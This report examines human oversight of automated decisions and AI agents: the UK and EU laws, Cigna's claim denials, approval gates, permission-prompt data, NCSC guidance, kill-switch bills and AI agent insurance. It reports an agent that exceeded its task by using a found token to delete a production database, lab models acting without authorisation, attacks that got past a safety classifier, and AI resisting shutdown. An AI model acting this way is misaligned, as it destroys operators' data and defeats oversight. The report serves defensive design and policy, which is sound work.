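The UK has replaced Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act does not set a minimum time for human review or a required rate at which reviewers disagree with the system, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

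The UK's new rules make it easier for companies to automate many significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result, and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for health data, so a health insurer has less freedom than a mobile phone company. The changes are now in force, according to *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

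### Human oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR covers decisions about people, whatever software produces them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" AI systems. Their developers must build them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
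- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A developer can satisfy much of Article 14 with good screens, instructions and controls, but a reviewer with 60,000 cases a month will still approve nearly everything, however well the override works. The organisation's duty to provide support is therefore the requirement most relevant to a case like Cigna's.

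The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks stop the second person from copying the first, although a lookalike may still fool both. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which may exempt many of the likely users.

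High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and both the developer and the user generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. Six months may be too short for someone who wants to challenge a decision in court. Cigna says it denied the claim of one of the two remaining patients in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit began.

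The EU has delayed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The AI Act's requirements might not cover a European version of PXDX. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but does not clearly include private insurers' decisions on claims. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is how Cigna describes PXDX. The GDPR has neither limit, so it would probably protect patients in Europe from such a system better than the AI Act would.

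### How a regulator could check

The ICO's toolkit describes "meaningful" review in terms of things an auditor can ask for. It separates ways to meet the regulator's expectations from options an organisation may consider.

| Expectations | Options |
|---|---|
| A log of overrides, with the reasons | "Mystery shopping" with misleading information |
| A manageable caseload and enough time for each case | A fallback, such as a manual or partly manual process |
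| Independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions | An agreed period for using the fallback while developers fix the system |
| Suitable qualifications and training | Standard checklists and procedures |
| A test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and tolerances | Tools to find errors that reviewers introduce |
| Checks on any outsourced reviews | Manual reviews if automated decisions fall below the set standard |

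If a British insurer used a system like PXDX, an auditor could start with caseloads, which need no special test. One of Cigna's medical directors denied about 60,000 claims in a month. A doctor who did nothing else for 160 working hours would have had 9.6 seconds for each. Even without a record of how long each claim took, an auditor could conclude that the doctor had not reviewed them properly.

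Next, the auditor could read the override log. An empty log for 60,000 claims would need an explanation. If the log had 600 entries, the auditor could check the reasons given to see whether the doctors had used information from patients' files. If the reason for all 600 was something like "wrong code", that would suggest that nobody was considering the medical questions.

Reviewers' independence is harder to judge from documents. The ICO expects job descriptions and reporting lines to show it, but the auditor should also ask how managers assess the reviewers. A doctor who is scored each month only on speed has a reason to agree with the software, even if the job description says the doctor is independent.

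Mystery shopping is the most direct test of whether reviewers can disagree with the software. The toolkit's description is unclear, but it seems to mean giving reviewers misleading information and seeing how they respond. At the insurer, the auditor could create a claim that the software marks for denial even though the patient's file plainly shows that the treatment was necessary. A reviewer who never opens the file will deny it. A few dozen such claims would be enough to show that reviewers catch almost no wrongful denials, but proving that good reviewers rarely miss one takes hundreds.

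It seems a mistake to leave testing reviewers with planted errors optional. An organisation can keep the override log the ICO expects and still not know how many errors its reviewers missed. The expected test plan covers the system's accuracy and bias, so an insurer could carry it out without testing its reviewers. Planted errors should be part of the minimum testing for decisions that can deprive someone of their treatment or savings.

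The fallback should also be mandatory if the insurer could not keep processing claims without it. If an audit found that PXDX was wrong too often, Cigna could switch it off and pay the small claims automatically, as it used to do with the nerve test. An insurer that used software to decide on urgent surgery would need enough clinicians to take over, because paying for everything might be too expensive and denying everything would be dangerous.

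The toolkit is guidance, so an organisation could comply with the law in another way. But the ICO warns that a review without substance may breach data protection law. An insurer that had no log or test results and gave its reviewers an impossible caseload would struggle to argue that its review was meaningful.

### Do these mandates legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements like these can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. A government can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it, which makes the algorithm seem acceptable without making it any safer. That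 person may also take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes, while the agency that chose it and the company that sold it avoid responsibility.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

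Much of his criticism applies to PXDX, although Cigna is a private company. The system ran for more than a decade in an industry where many states require a doctor to review medical denials. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that some colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the legal department had approved it. The denial letters carried the names of individual doctors, which made an automatic result look like a medical opinion. If Cigna had disclosed the automation, patients might have been more willing to appeal.

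The best reply to Green is that a mandate gives people something to enforce. In the California case, the court dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Mondaq, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Their challenge to PXDX survived because the plans promised a decision by a medical director and state law required one by a clinician. Without those requirements, each patient might have had to prove that a particular test was necessary, and few would have sued over a few hundred dollars.

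Mandates can also protect people whose circumstances the software doesn't take into account. A clinician who reads the file can learn that a patient has symptoms that have no code, and testing before launch won't reveal every such case. Green's approach also depends on officials examining the evidence properly, and they could approve algorithms as carelessly as some reviewers approve denials. A single approval can go out of date when the software or the caseload changes.

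Green's argument is stronger against mandates that require only a person's involvement, because Cigna's signatures could arguably have satisfied one. It is weaker if the mandate also makes the organisation prove, before launch and regularly afterwards, that its reviewers catch errors. Green would require similar evidence, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether someone outside the organisation should have to approve the system first. Outside approval seems worth the delay for software that can deny coverage for surgery. For a $350 blood test, a regulator could reasonably let the insurer start without approval, provided that the regulator can inspect the evidence on the reviewers' performance and order the insurer to reopen past denials if they fail to catch errors.

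## Software agents that can change live systems

*Software agents* are programs built on a language model that receive a goal and access to other systems, then choose their own steps. Companies now give them the power to delete databases. An insurer can reverse a wrongful denial months later, but a deleted database may be permanently lost within seconds. Many agents ask a person to approve each command, but users approve nearly all commands, including most of the dangerous ones in one large test.

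### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system.

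The agent then found a credential that did not match. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the production database, which customers were using, and its recent backups. The deletion took about nine seconds.

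PocketOS founder Jer Crane described 30 hours of disruption in a post on X the next day. He and Railway later said the data had been restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

The Verge advises caution about the details of Crane's account because some of it comes from the agent itself, which he said had "confessed in writing". A language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible reason even if it is not the real one. Railway's record of the requests it received would be better evidence. In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable described calling such agents "rogue" as "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

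### What could have saved the data

The agent deleted the volume with an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised how much that token allowed. If the token had worked only on the staging environment, Railway would have refused the request. Limiting the agent's own permissions would not have been enough, because it could use any other token it found, so PocketOS also needed to keep powerful tokens where the agent couldn't read them.

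Railway's API carried out destructive requests without asking for confirmation, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. The confirmation has to reach a person by a route the agent can't use, such as a prompt on the person's phone. Requiring the name of whatever is about to be deleted, as many websites do, would not reliably stop an agent, because it can type the name too.

Railway could also have hidden the volume for a few days before erasing it. PocketOS would still have had an outage, but a short one, since somebody could have restored the volume as soon as they noticed.

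The backups were no help because they were on the same volume as the database. Like the overfill protection at the vapour recovery unit, they depended on the thing whose failure they were meant to guard against. A nightly copy with another provider, under a separate login, would have limited the loss to a day's records.

A person watching the agent could hardly have prevented the deletion. They would have had to notice that the agent had picked up a token, realise that the token worked on production, and stop the agent before it sent the command. A routine task in staging would have given them no reason to be suspicious. Once Railway had the command, stopping Cursor would probably have changed nothing, because Railway was carrying out the deletion. The time budget therefore ended when the agent sent the command, before the nine seconds began.

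### How an approval gate works

An *approval gate* is a check between the agent and the system it wants to change. It should run separately from the agent, because an agent that misjudges an action will probably misjudge its risk as well. The gate works in four steps:

1. It classifies the action by whether anyone can reverse it, how much money or data is at stake, and how many people or systems it affects.
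2. It allows the action, delays it, or blocks it until a person approves.
3. If a person has to decide, it shows them exactly what the action will do.
4. It records the request, what the reviewer saw, the answer and the result.

A company might set its gate like this:

| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | Who or what it affects | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an error log | Nothing to reverse | One system | Allow |
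| Edit code in a separate copy | Yes | One project | Allow |
| Pay a regular supplier $2,000 | Only if the supplier agrees | One supplier | Delay 30 minutes |
| Email every customer | No | All customers | Block until approved |
| Delete the production database | Only from a separate backup | All customers | Block until approved |

Classifying commands by risk is the difficult part, because a command to "run the clean-up script" could remove some temporary files or a whole database, depending on the script. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a framework for estimating the risk of actions that defend a network, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. But ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions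 really are. Until then, a gate that can't determine what a command will do should treat it as dangerous.

The approval request should also show the reviewer what the command would do. "Delete volume 7f3c?" gives the reviewer very little information, whereas "Permanently delete the production database, used by 90 customers, and its 14 backups. No other copy exists" is hard to approve by accident. The gate should get these facts from the hosting company rather than from the agent, which may have misidentified the data as test data. The approval should cover only that command and expire after a few minutes, so that the agent can't use it for something else.

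A delay needs no approval, but it is useful only if a person or program checks the action before it takes effect. For example, a second program could compare the queue of payments with the invoices, or a clerk could review the queue every 20 minutes.

### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on Claude Code, its coding agent. It introduced an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and risky), rather than the user, checks each action. Anthropic made this mode the default for many customers in August 2026 and has since announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

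Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* took an earlier figure of 93% as a sign that the human in the loop was not working as designed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

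A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove this by itself. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the same post, Anthropic does not report how often users interrupted Claude mid-task, which would have shown how closely people watch an agent that doesn't ask for permission.

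The best evidence of approval fatigue comes from a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| | Testers stopped it | Testers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
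| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. (Two of the numbers in the table were calculated from the totals.) Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because they stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier allowed, or about 5%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Showing people fewer prompts should therefore help, but even early in a session testers missed about five in six. The prompts must have made danger hard to spot, or the testers had little reason to look for it. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than an engineer with a live database, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

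Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run Claude for longer. In its other comparison, which covered sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

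Apollo Research, an independent AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the rate fell to 7%. Anthropic points out that these attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so neither figure is the miss rate on real work. Anthropic does not report what share of harmless commands the classifier blocks. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

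If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to judge an agent that has just tried several risky actions. The user may be less tired than someone who has clicked through 50 prompts, but may also have been doing something else for an hour.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Given its own results, this makes sense only if the review isn't just another prompt in a long series. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Reviewing an agent's plan in advance would not replace checks like his, because the agent can depart from the plan. PocketOS's agent apparently decided to delete the volume only after it ran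 into the credential problem, so a plan written at the start would not have included the deletion.

### The NCSC's advice on limiting agents

If people catch so few dangerous commands, a company should prevent the agent from carrying out the worst ones. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 largely covers how to do this. Earlier that year, AI models that laboratories were testing took unauthorised actions on outside systems, and these incidents prompted both the advice and a kill-switch bill in the US Congress.

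The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) describes the NCSC's three levels of supervision: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-out-of-the-loop, where nobody reviews the agent's work. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical limits, real-time monitoring, and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

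Written instructions are not enough, partly because an agent can lose them. During a long task, it may summarise earlier text to save space, and the summary might leave out an instruction such as "never touch production". The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns against relying on them alone. It also warns against relying only on the safety features built into a model, because people may find ways around them.

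The technical limits would have helped PocketOS more. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire quickly. A separate program can add the credential to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. In judging how much damage an agent could do, the NCSC counts every credential the agent can reach, which would include a token that nobody meant it to have.

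Agents should also run in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that controls what they can contact. The NCSC's scale of network limits runs from unrestricted access to the strictest level, where the model runs locally with no outside connection. In between, the organisation can allow only certain addresses, though this might not have protected PocketOS. If Railway used one address for both staging and production, the list could not have blocked the deletion without also blocking harmless requests, and PocketOS would have needed a filter that checked the contents of each request.

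The NCSC suggests running the first trials of agents in office hours, and running them unattended at night or at weekends only after the controls have proved effective. During these trials, a company could plant a fake production token in the staging environment and see whether the agent tries to use it. If it does, the filter should stop the request and somebody should get an alert.

In May, the NCSC advised that before deploying an agent, organisations should decide who can stop it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. In August, it added that they should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may include cutting the agent off from the network and from the model that runs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC expects formal guidance to replace the August advice.

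### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

As with a trading firm's kill switch, stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. It may not even stop actions the agent has already requested.

Imagine an agent that pays a company's suppliers. One afternoon it reads last month's file by mistake and tells the bank to pay 600 invoices a second time, at an average of $2,000 each. The bank sends ten payments a minute. After 20 minutes a clerk notices, by which time 200 payments worth $400,000 have gone. The company then has five things to do:

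1. **Halt the agent.** This takes seconds and prevents new instructions, but the bank already has all 600 and keeps paying.
2. **Cancel the queue.** If the clerk can do this at once, the other 400 payments never leave. If it takes 15 minutes to find someone with the authority, another 150 go out, worth $300,000.
3. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** Otherwise a second copy of the agent, or an automatic restart, could send the file again.
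4. **Find the completed payments.** The company compares the bank's records with the invoices. It can't rely on the agent's own log, which may be missing payments that the agent sent just before it stopped.
5. **Recover the money and correct the accounts.** The company asks suppliers for refunds or deducts the money from their next invoices.

If the company recovers 90% of the money, it loses $40,000 when the clerk cancels the queue immediately and $70,000 when the clerk takes 15 minutes to cancel it.

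The order matters because revoking the agent's login first locks the company out of its own queue if no other login can cancel payments. If the payroll system uses the same login, staff may not get their wages. Giving the clerk a separate login prevents the lockout, and giving each agent its own identity prevents the payroll problem. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent* adds that the person responsible for an agent should be able to act without several layers of approval.

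Restoring a backup can also make things worse. If the company restored its accounts from the noon backup, they would no longer show the duplicate payments, and nobody would know to ask for the money back. Because the payments were made, the accounts need correcting entries instead. If a database has been deleted, however, the company should restore the old copy and then add any records created since the backup.

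The approval gate in the earlier table would have delayed each payment by 30 minutes. The clerk who noticed after 20 minutes could have cancelled all 600 and lost nothing. A limit on the hourly total would also have stopped the $1.2 million batch, but a limit on single payments would not have helped, because $2,000 is an ordinary payment to a regular supplier. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would have been simpler still.

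### When the model disappears

A company can also lose access to an agent it still wants to use. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. For a customer who depended on one of them, the suspension was much like a long outage, except that the customer could not fix it and might not know when it would end.

To keep working, such a customer needed another model that it had already tried on the same tasks, ideally from a different company, since an order might cover everything one developer sells. The customer also needed its own copies of its instructions, records and test cases, and a list of which jobs used the suspended model. Some jobs would have stopped halfway, so staff needed to see which steps were complete before another model or a person took over.

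A new model makes different mistakes, so after switching models the company can't assume that its approval gate and reviewers will catch as many as before. It should repeat its tests with known errors and, at first, give the new model less freedom than the old one had. If the classifier that checks commands runs on the same developer's models as the agent, both may become unavailable at once. If that happens, the gate should block risky actions instead of letting them through unchecked.

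For some jobs the best fallback is a person. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, four clerks could process 384 in an eight-hour day. They would fall 616 behind every day, but if only 300 of each day's invoices were urgent, they could still pay those on time. The company would need to know in advance which ones were urgent, and the clerks would need to remember how to pay an invoice without the agent.

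### Should the law require a kill switch?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their own models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House on 23 July 2026. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

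The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or turn it off entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials would have no switch of their own, but could check compliance through audits and inspections. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

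The bill would still need to pass both chambers of Congress and get President Trump's signature, which looks difficult because his administration strongly opposes slowing AI development. In the UK, legislators rejected a kill-switch amendment. TechRadar reports that the government is likely to add some AI protections to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. California issued an order in September 2026 that asks for independent verification of any shutoff.

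Lieu mainly argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their systems, even as those systems start to carry out financial transactions or control transport (Nairametrics, *AI Kill Switch*, 2026). Companies can't easily build a shutdown mechanism during an emergency. A company that loses money for every hour its model is off also has a reason to delay shutting it down, especially if other people bear most of the harm.

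Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He thinks that officials are more likely to misuse the power, and that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

He is probably right about speed. No official could have issued an order in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database, and the damage was almost certainly far below the bill's thresholds. A federal switch could help only in an emergency that lasts hours or days. It would also do little about a model that someone has copied to their own computers, since the developer could turn off only the copies it runs.

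Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If hospitals or emergency dispatchers rely on it, turning it off may endanger more people than leaving it on. The bill partly addresses this by letting officials start by shutting off a single ability, and by letting them require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But an untested backup may not handle the load if every customer moves to it at once.

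The duty to maintain a shutoff seems easier to justify than the government's power to order its use. A shutoff costs a large developer little, and the company needs one anyway. Thierer's worry about a legal minimum is strongest if a developer can comply by describing its switch in a document. Independent verification, which California asks for, would make that harder if the inspector watches the switch being used. The inspector could pick one group of servers without warning, time how long the last request takes to stop, check that no agent is still sending commands, and confirm that customers' work has moved to the backup. The model should play no part in carrying out the shutdown, because the bill is meant for cases where it might resist.

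## Insurance for AI agents and the evidence underwriters ask for

An insurer that has to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has good reason to find out how a company supervises the agent. A few insurers now sell cover for AI agents, some of it linked to AIUC-1, a private standard with its own certificate. Agents go through thousands of tests to earn the certificate, but the standard makes human review of their riskiest actions optional.

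### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voices, which its customers use for agents that answer calls, sell products and book appointments. On 11 February 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the standard, announced that insurers would cover these agents' actions (*ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance*, 2026).

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, describes a policy that can cover leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations. For example, an airline might have to honour a non-existent discount that its voice agent promised a caller, as Air Canada did after its chatbot invented one.

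To qualify, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but did not say how many tests they failed. Each category had an average of 417 tests, so even passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, by the calculation used for seeded errors. The failure rate on ordinary calls may be much lower, because the tests are deliberately hostile.

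The two companies did not name the insurers, calling them only "leading insurers". ElevenLabs gave no payout limit or list of exclusions, and did not say whether each customer needs its own certificate to get cover. It said that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the process in four weeks.

Lovable, whose agent writes software, earned the certificate in August 2026. The insurance in that case comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

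### Who writes the standard and who checks the agents

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI testing organisation METR. AIUC had raised about €47 million by September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

| Task | Who does it | How often |
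|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from security executives | Revised every quarter |
| Check policies, code, settings and logs | An auditor accredited by AIUC | Every year |
| Test the agent | AIUC | At least every three months |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | After reviewing the audit and test results |
| Provide the insurance | AIUC, with established insurers | For each policy |

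The first auditor was Schellman (2026), an American accounting firm. Sensiba, another firm, has provisional accreditation, and BSI also offers the service (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). According to Sensiba, auditors must examine the live system's code, settings and logs, which are better evidence than a policy document. AIUC uses AI to run and analyse its tests, and people make the final check. Those people could also have automation bias, so it would be useful to know how often they catch a wrong result.

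A certificate covers only the agent that the company chose to submit. A certificate for an agent that answers questions about opening hours would be little help to a buyer whose agent issues refunds. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data the audit included, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### What AIUC-1 requires of human reviewers

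AIUC-1 divides its controls into core ones, which a company "should" have, and supplemental ones, which it "may" have. Some whole requirements are also optional. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, includes the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1. In that release, C007, on flagging high-risk outputs for review, is optional, and D003.4, on human approval of sensitive actions, is supplemental. A later quarterly release could change either classification.

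myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a copy of C007 from April 2026, lists typical evidence for each part.

| Control | What the company does | Status | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C007.1 | Defines high-risk outputs | Core, if the company selects C007 | A policy document |
| C007.2 | Detects them automatically | Core, if the company selects C007 | A screenshot of the detection code or settings |
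| C007.3 | Assigns reviewers and tracks their decisions | Supplemental | A written procedure or the settings of a ticketing system |
| D003.4 | Requires a person's approval for sensitive actions | Supplemental | None listed in AIUC's submission |

A company could therefore meet the core parts of C007 with a document and a screenshot, even if nobody had read the 400 flagged calls in its queue. Unlike the April copy, the July release includes regular reviews of "workflow effectiveness" among its examples for C007.3, but these are still supplemental. Neither C007 nor D003.4 includes a measure of the share of the agent's errors that reviewers miss.

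For D003.4, an auditor could reasonably ask for the approval gate's settings and a log of approvals and refusals. The auditor could also watch what happens when the agent requests a sensitive action while the reviewer is away. If the action goes ahead without the reviewer's answer, the gate doesn't work.

The core controls on an agent's tools are stricter. Companies should restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate and value of its transactions, and log what it does. Outside experts should test at least every three months whether they can get it to take unauthorised actions. AIUC has a good case for putting hard limits ahead of human approval, because the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

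But a company that does rely on reviewers should have to show that those reviewers catch errors. AIUC could add such a test with little extra work, because it already provokes agents into risky behaviour every quarter. It could add a sample of the resulting outputs to the reviewers' normal queue as seeded errors.

### AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published draft practices for banks and other financial institutions in June 2026. AIUC supported the draft but asked for clearer examples of the evidence institutions should keep when their use of AI is important or risky.

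It recommended that staff be able to pause an agent, restrict it, revoke its access or move it to a safe state, and that institutions test whether this works. That is more than AIUC asks for in its own standard. The closest requirement there, C009, is optional and covers users' ability to pause, stop or redirect a system, without mentioning a test. (AIUC-1's separate plans for handling failures do give the ability to freeze the system as an example.)

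AIUC also wants institutions to record what an agent did, including its tool calls, the permissions it used, any human approvals or overrides, and the results. It advises them not to rely on a model's account of its own reasoning as evidence, because the model may not have followed the steps it describes. Records of approvals and overrides can help an investigator find out who allowed a bad payment, but they don't show how many others got through unless someone also checks which decisions were wrong.

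Institutions should reassess an agent after a *material change*, one that could alter its risks or weaken its controls. AIUC's examples include a new model, new tools, different approval thresholds and changes to human oversight. Institutions should also reassess an agent after a near miss. If a bank raised an agent's limit for refunds without approval from $100 to $500, it would need to retest the payment controls but probably not the privacy controls. If it also let the agent close accounts, it should reconsider whether to use the agent for that work at all. A rule like this might have led Citigroup to review the trading threshold that its staff raised in 2020 and left unchanged for more than two years.

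AIUC told the Board that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular institution has set the system up safely. By that reasoning, a bank that gives an ElevenLabs agent access to customers' accounts needs its own assessment, whatever certificate ElevenLabs holds.

### From the risk of a wrong refund to a decision

AIUC's submission includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. With invented details for an online shop, AIUC's steps would be:

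1. **Risk.** The agent could refund money to someone who isn't entitled to it.
2. **Control objective.** The agent may use only approved tools, within its limits. The shop sets these at $200 per refund and 50 refunds an hour, always to the original card.
3. **Implementation evidence.** The shop produces the tool's settings, the limits and the log of calls. It has also chosen the supplemental control, so a clerk must approve every refund above $100.
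4. **Independent test.** An outside tester tries to obtain a $5,000 refund, a refund to a different card, and another customer's records.
5. **Decision.** The report sets out the pass criteria, what failed, how the shop fixed it, the result of the retest, and the remaining risk. The shop decides whether to accept that risk.

The tester should record which control stopped each attempt. If the tool's limit blocked the $5,000 refund, that attempt provides no evidence about the clerk. To test the clerk, the tester needs to attempt a wrongful refund between $100 and $200, which the tool allows.

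An underwriter can estimate the largest likely loss from the limits and the time it takes to stop the agent:

largest loss = maximum refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If the shop needs three hours, the agent could pay out $30,000. If it goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, it could pay out $600,000. AIUC suggests institutions track similar figures, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make and the time needed to detect and reverse mistakes.

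The clerk should reduce the loss, but the underwriter can't tell by how much without a miss rate. A clerk who misses 30% of wrongful refunds prevents 70% of the losses on refunds above $100, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers prevents only about 14%. An underwriter who doesn't know the clerk's miss rate would be wise to base the price on the payment limits.

### Armilla and Munich Re

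Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests a model before insuring it and pays if the model's performance later gets much worse. CX Today's *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If the chatbot answered 10,000 questions a month, its wrong answers would rise from 500 to 1,500 a month.

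This suits a system that gradually gets worse. It is less useful for an agent that makes a single disastrous mistake, because one deletion in 10,000 actions would hardly change the average. A company worried about such a mistake also needs liability or property cover. Armilla sells a performance guarantee and a separate liability policy, according to GARP, an association for risk managers.

The contract also has to state whether it measures accuracy before or after human review. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 answers and miss 30% of the errors. If the chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the wrong answers that reach customers rise from 150 to 450, so the final accuracy is still 95.5%. A policy that measured the final answers against a 95% target would pay nothing, although the reviewers had three times as many errors to correct.

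Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers performance cover called aiSure. AI Standard of Care reports that the reinsurer treats hallucinations like other product failures, which it has covered since 2018. Wallens, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, wrote in 2025 that existing insurance for AI losses typically had low limits and very often excluded losses from model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance.

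### Older policies and AI exclusions

Many companies that use agents have only ordinary business insurance, which may not mention AI. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from such policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC does sell such a product, but the basic concern is plausible. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, also warns that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming.

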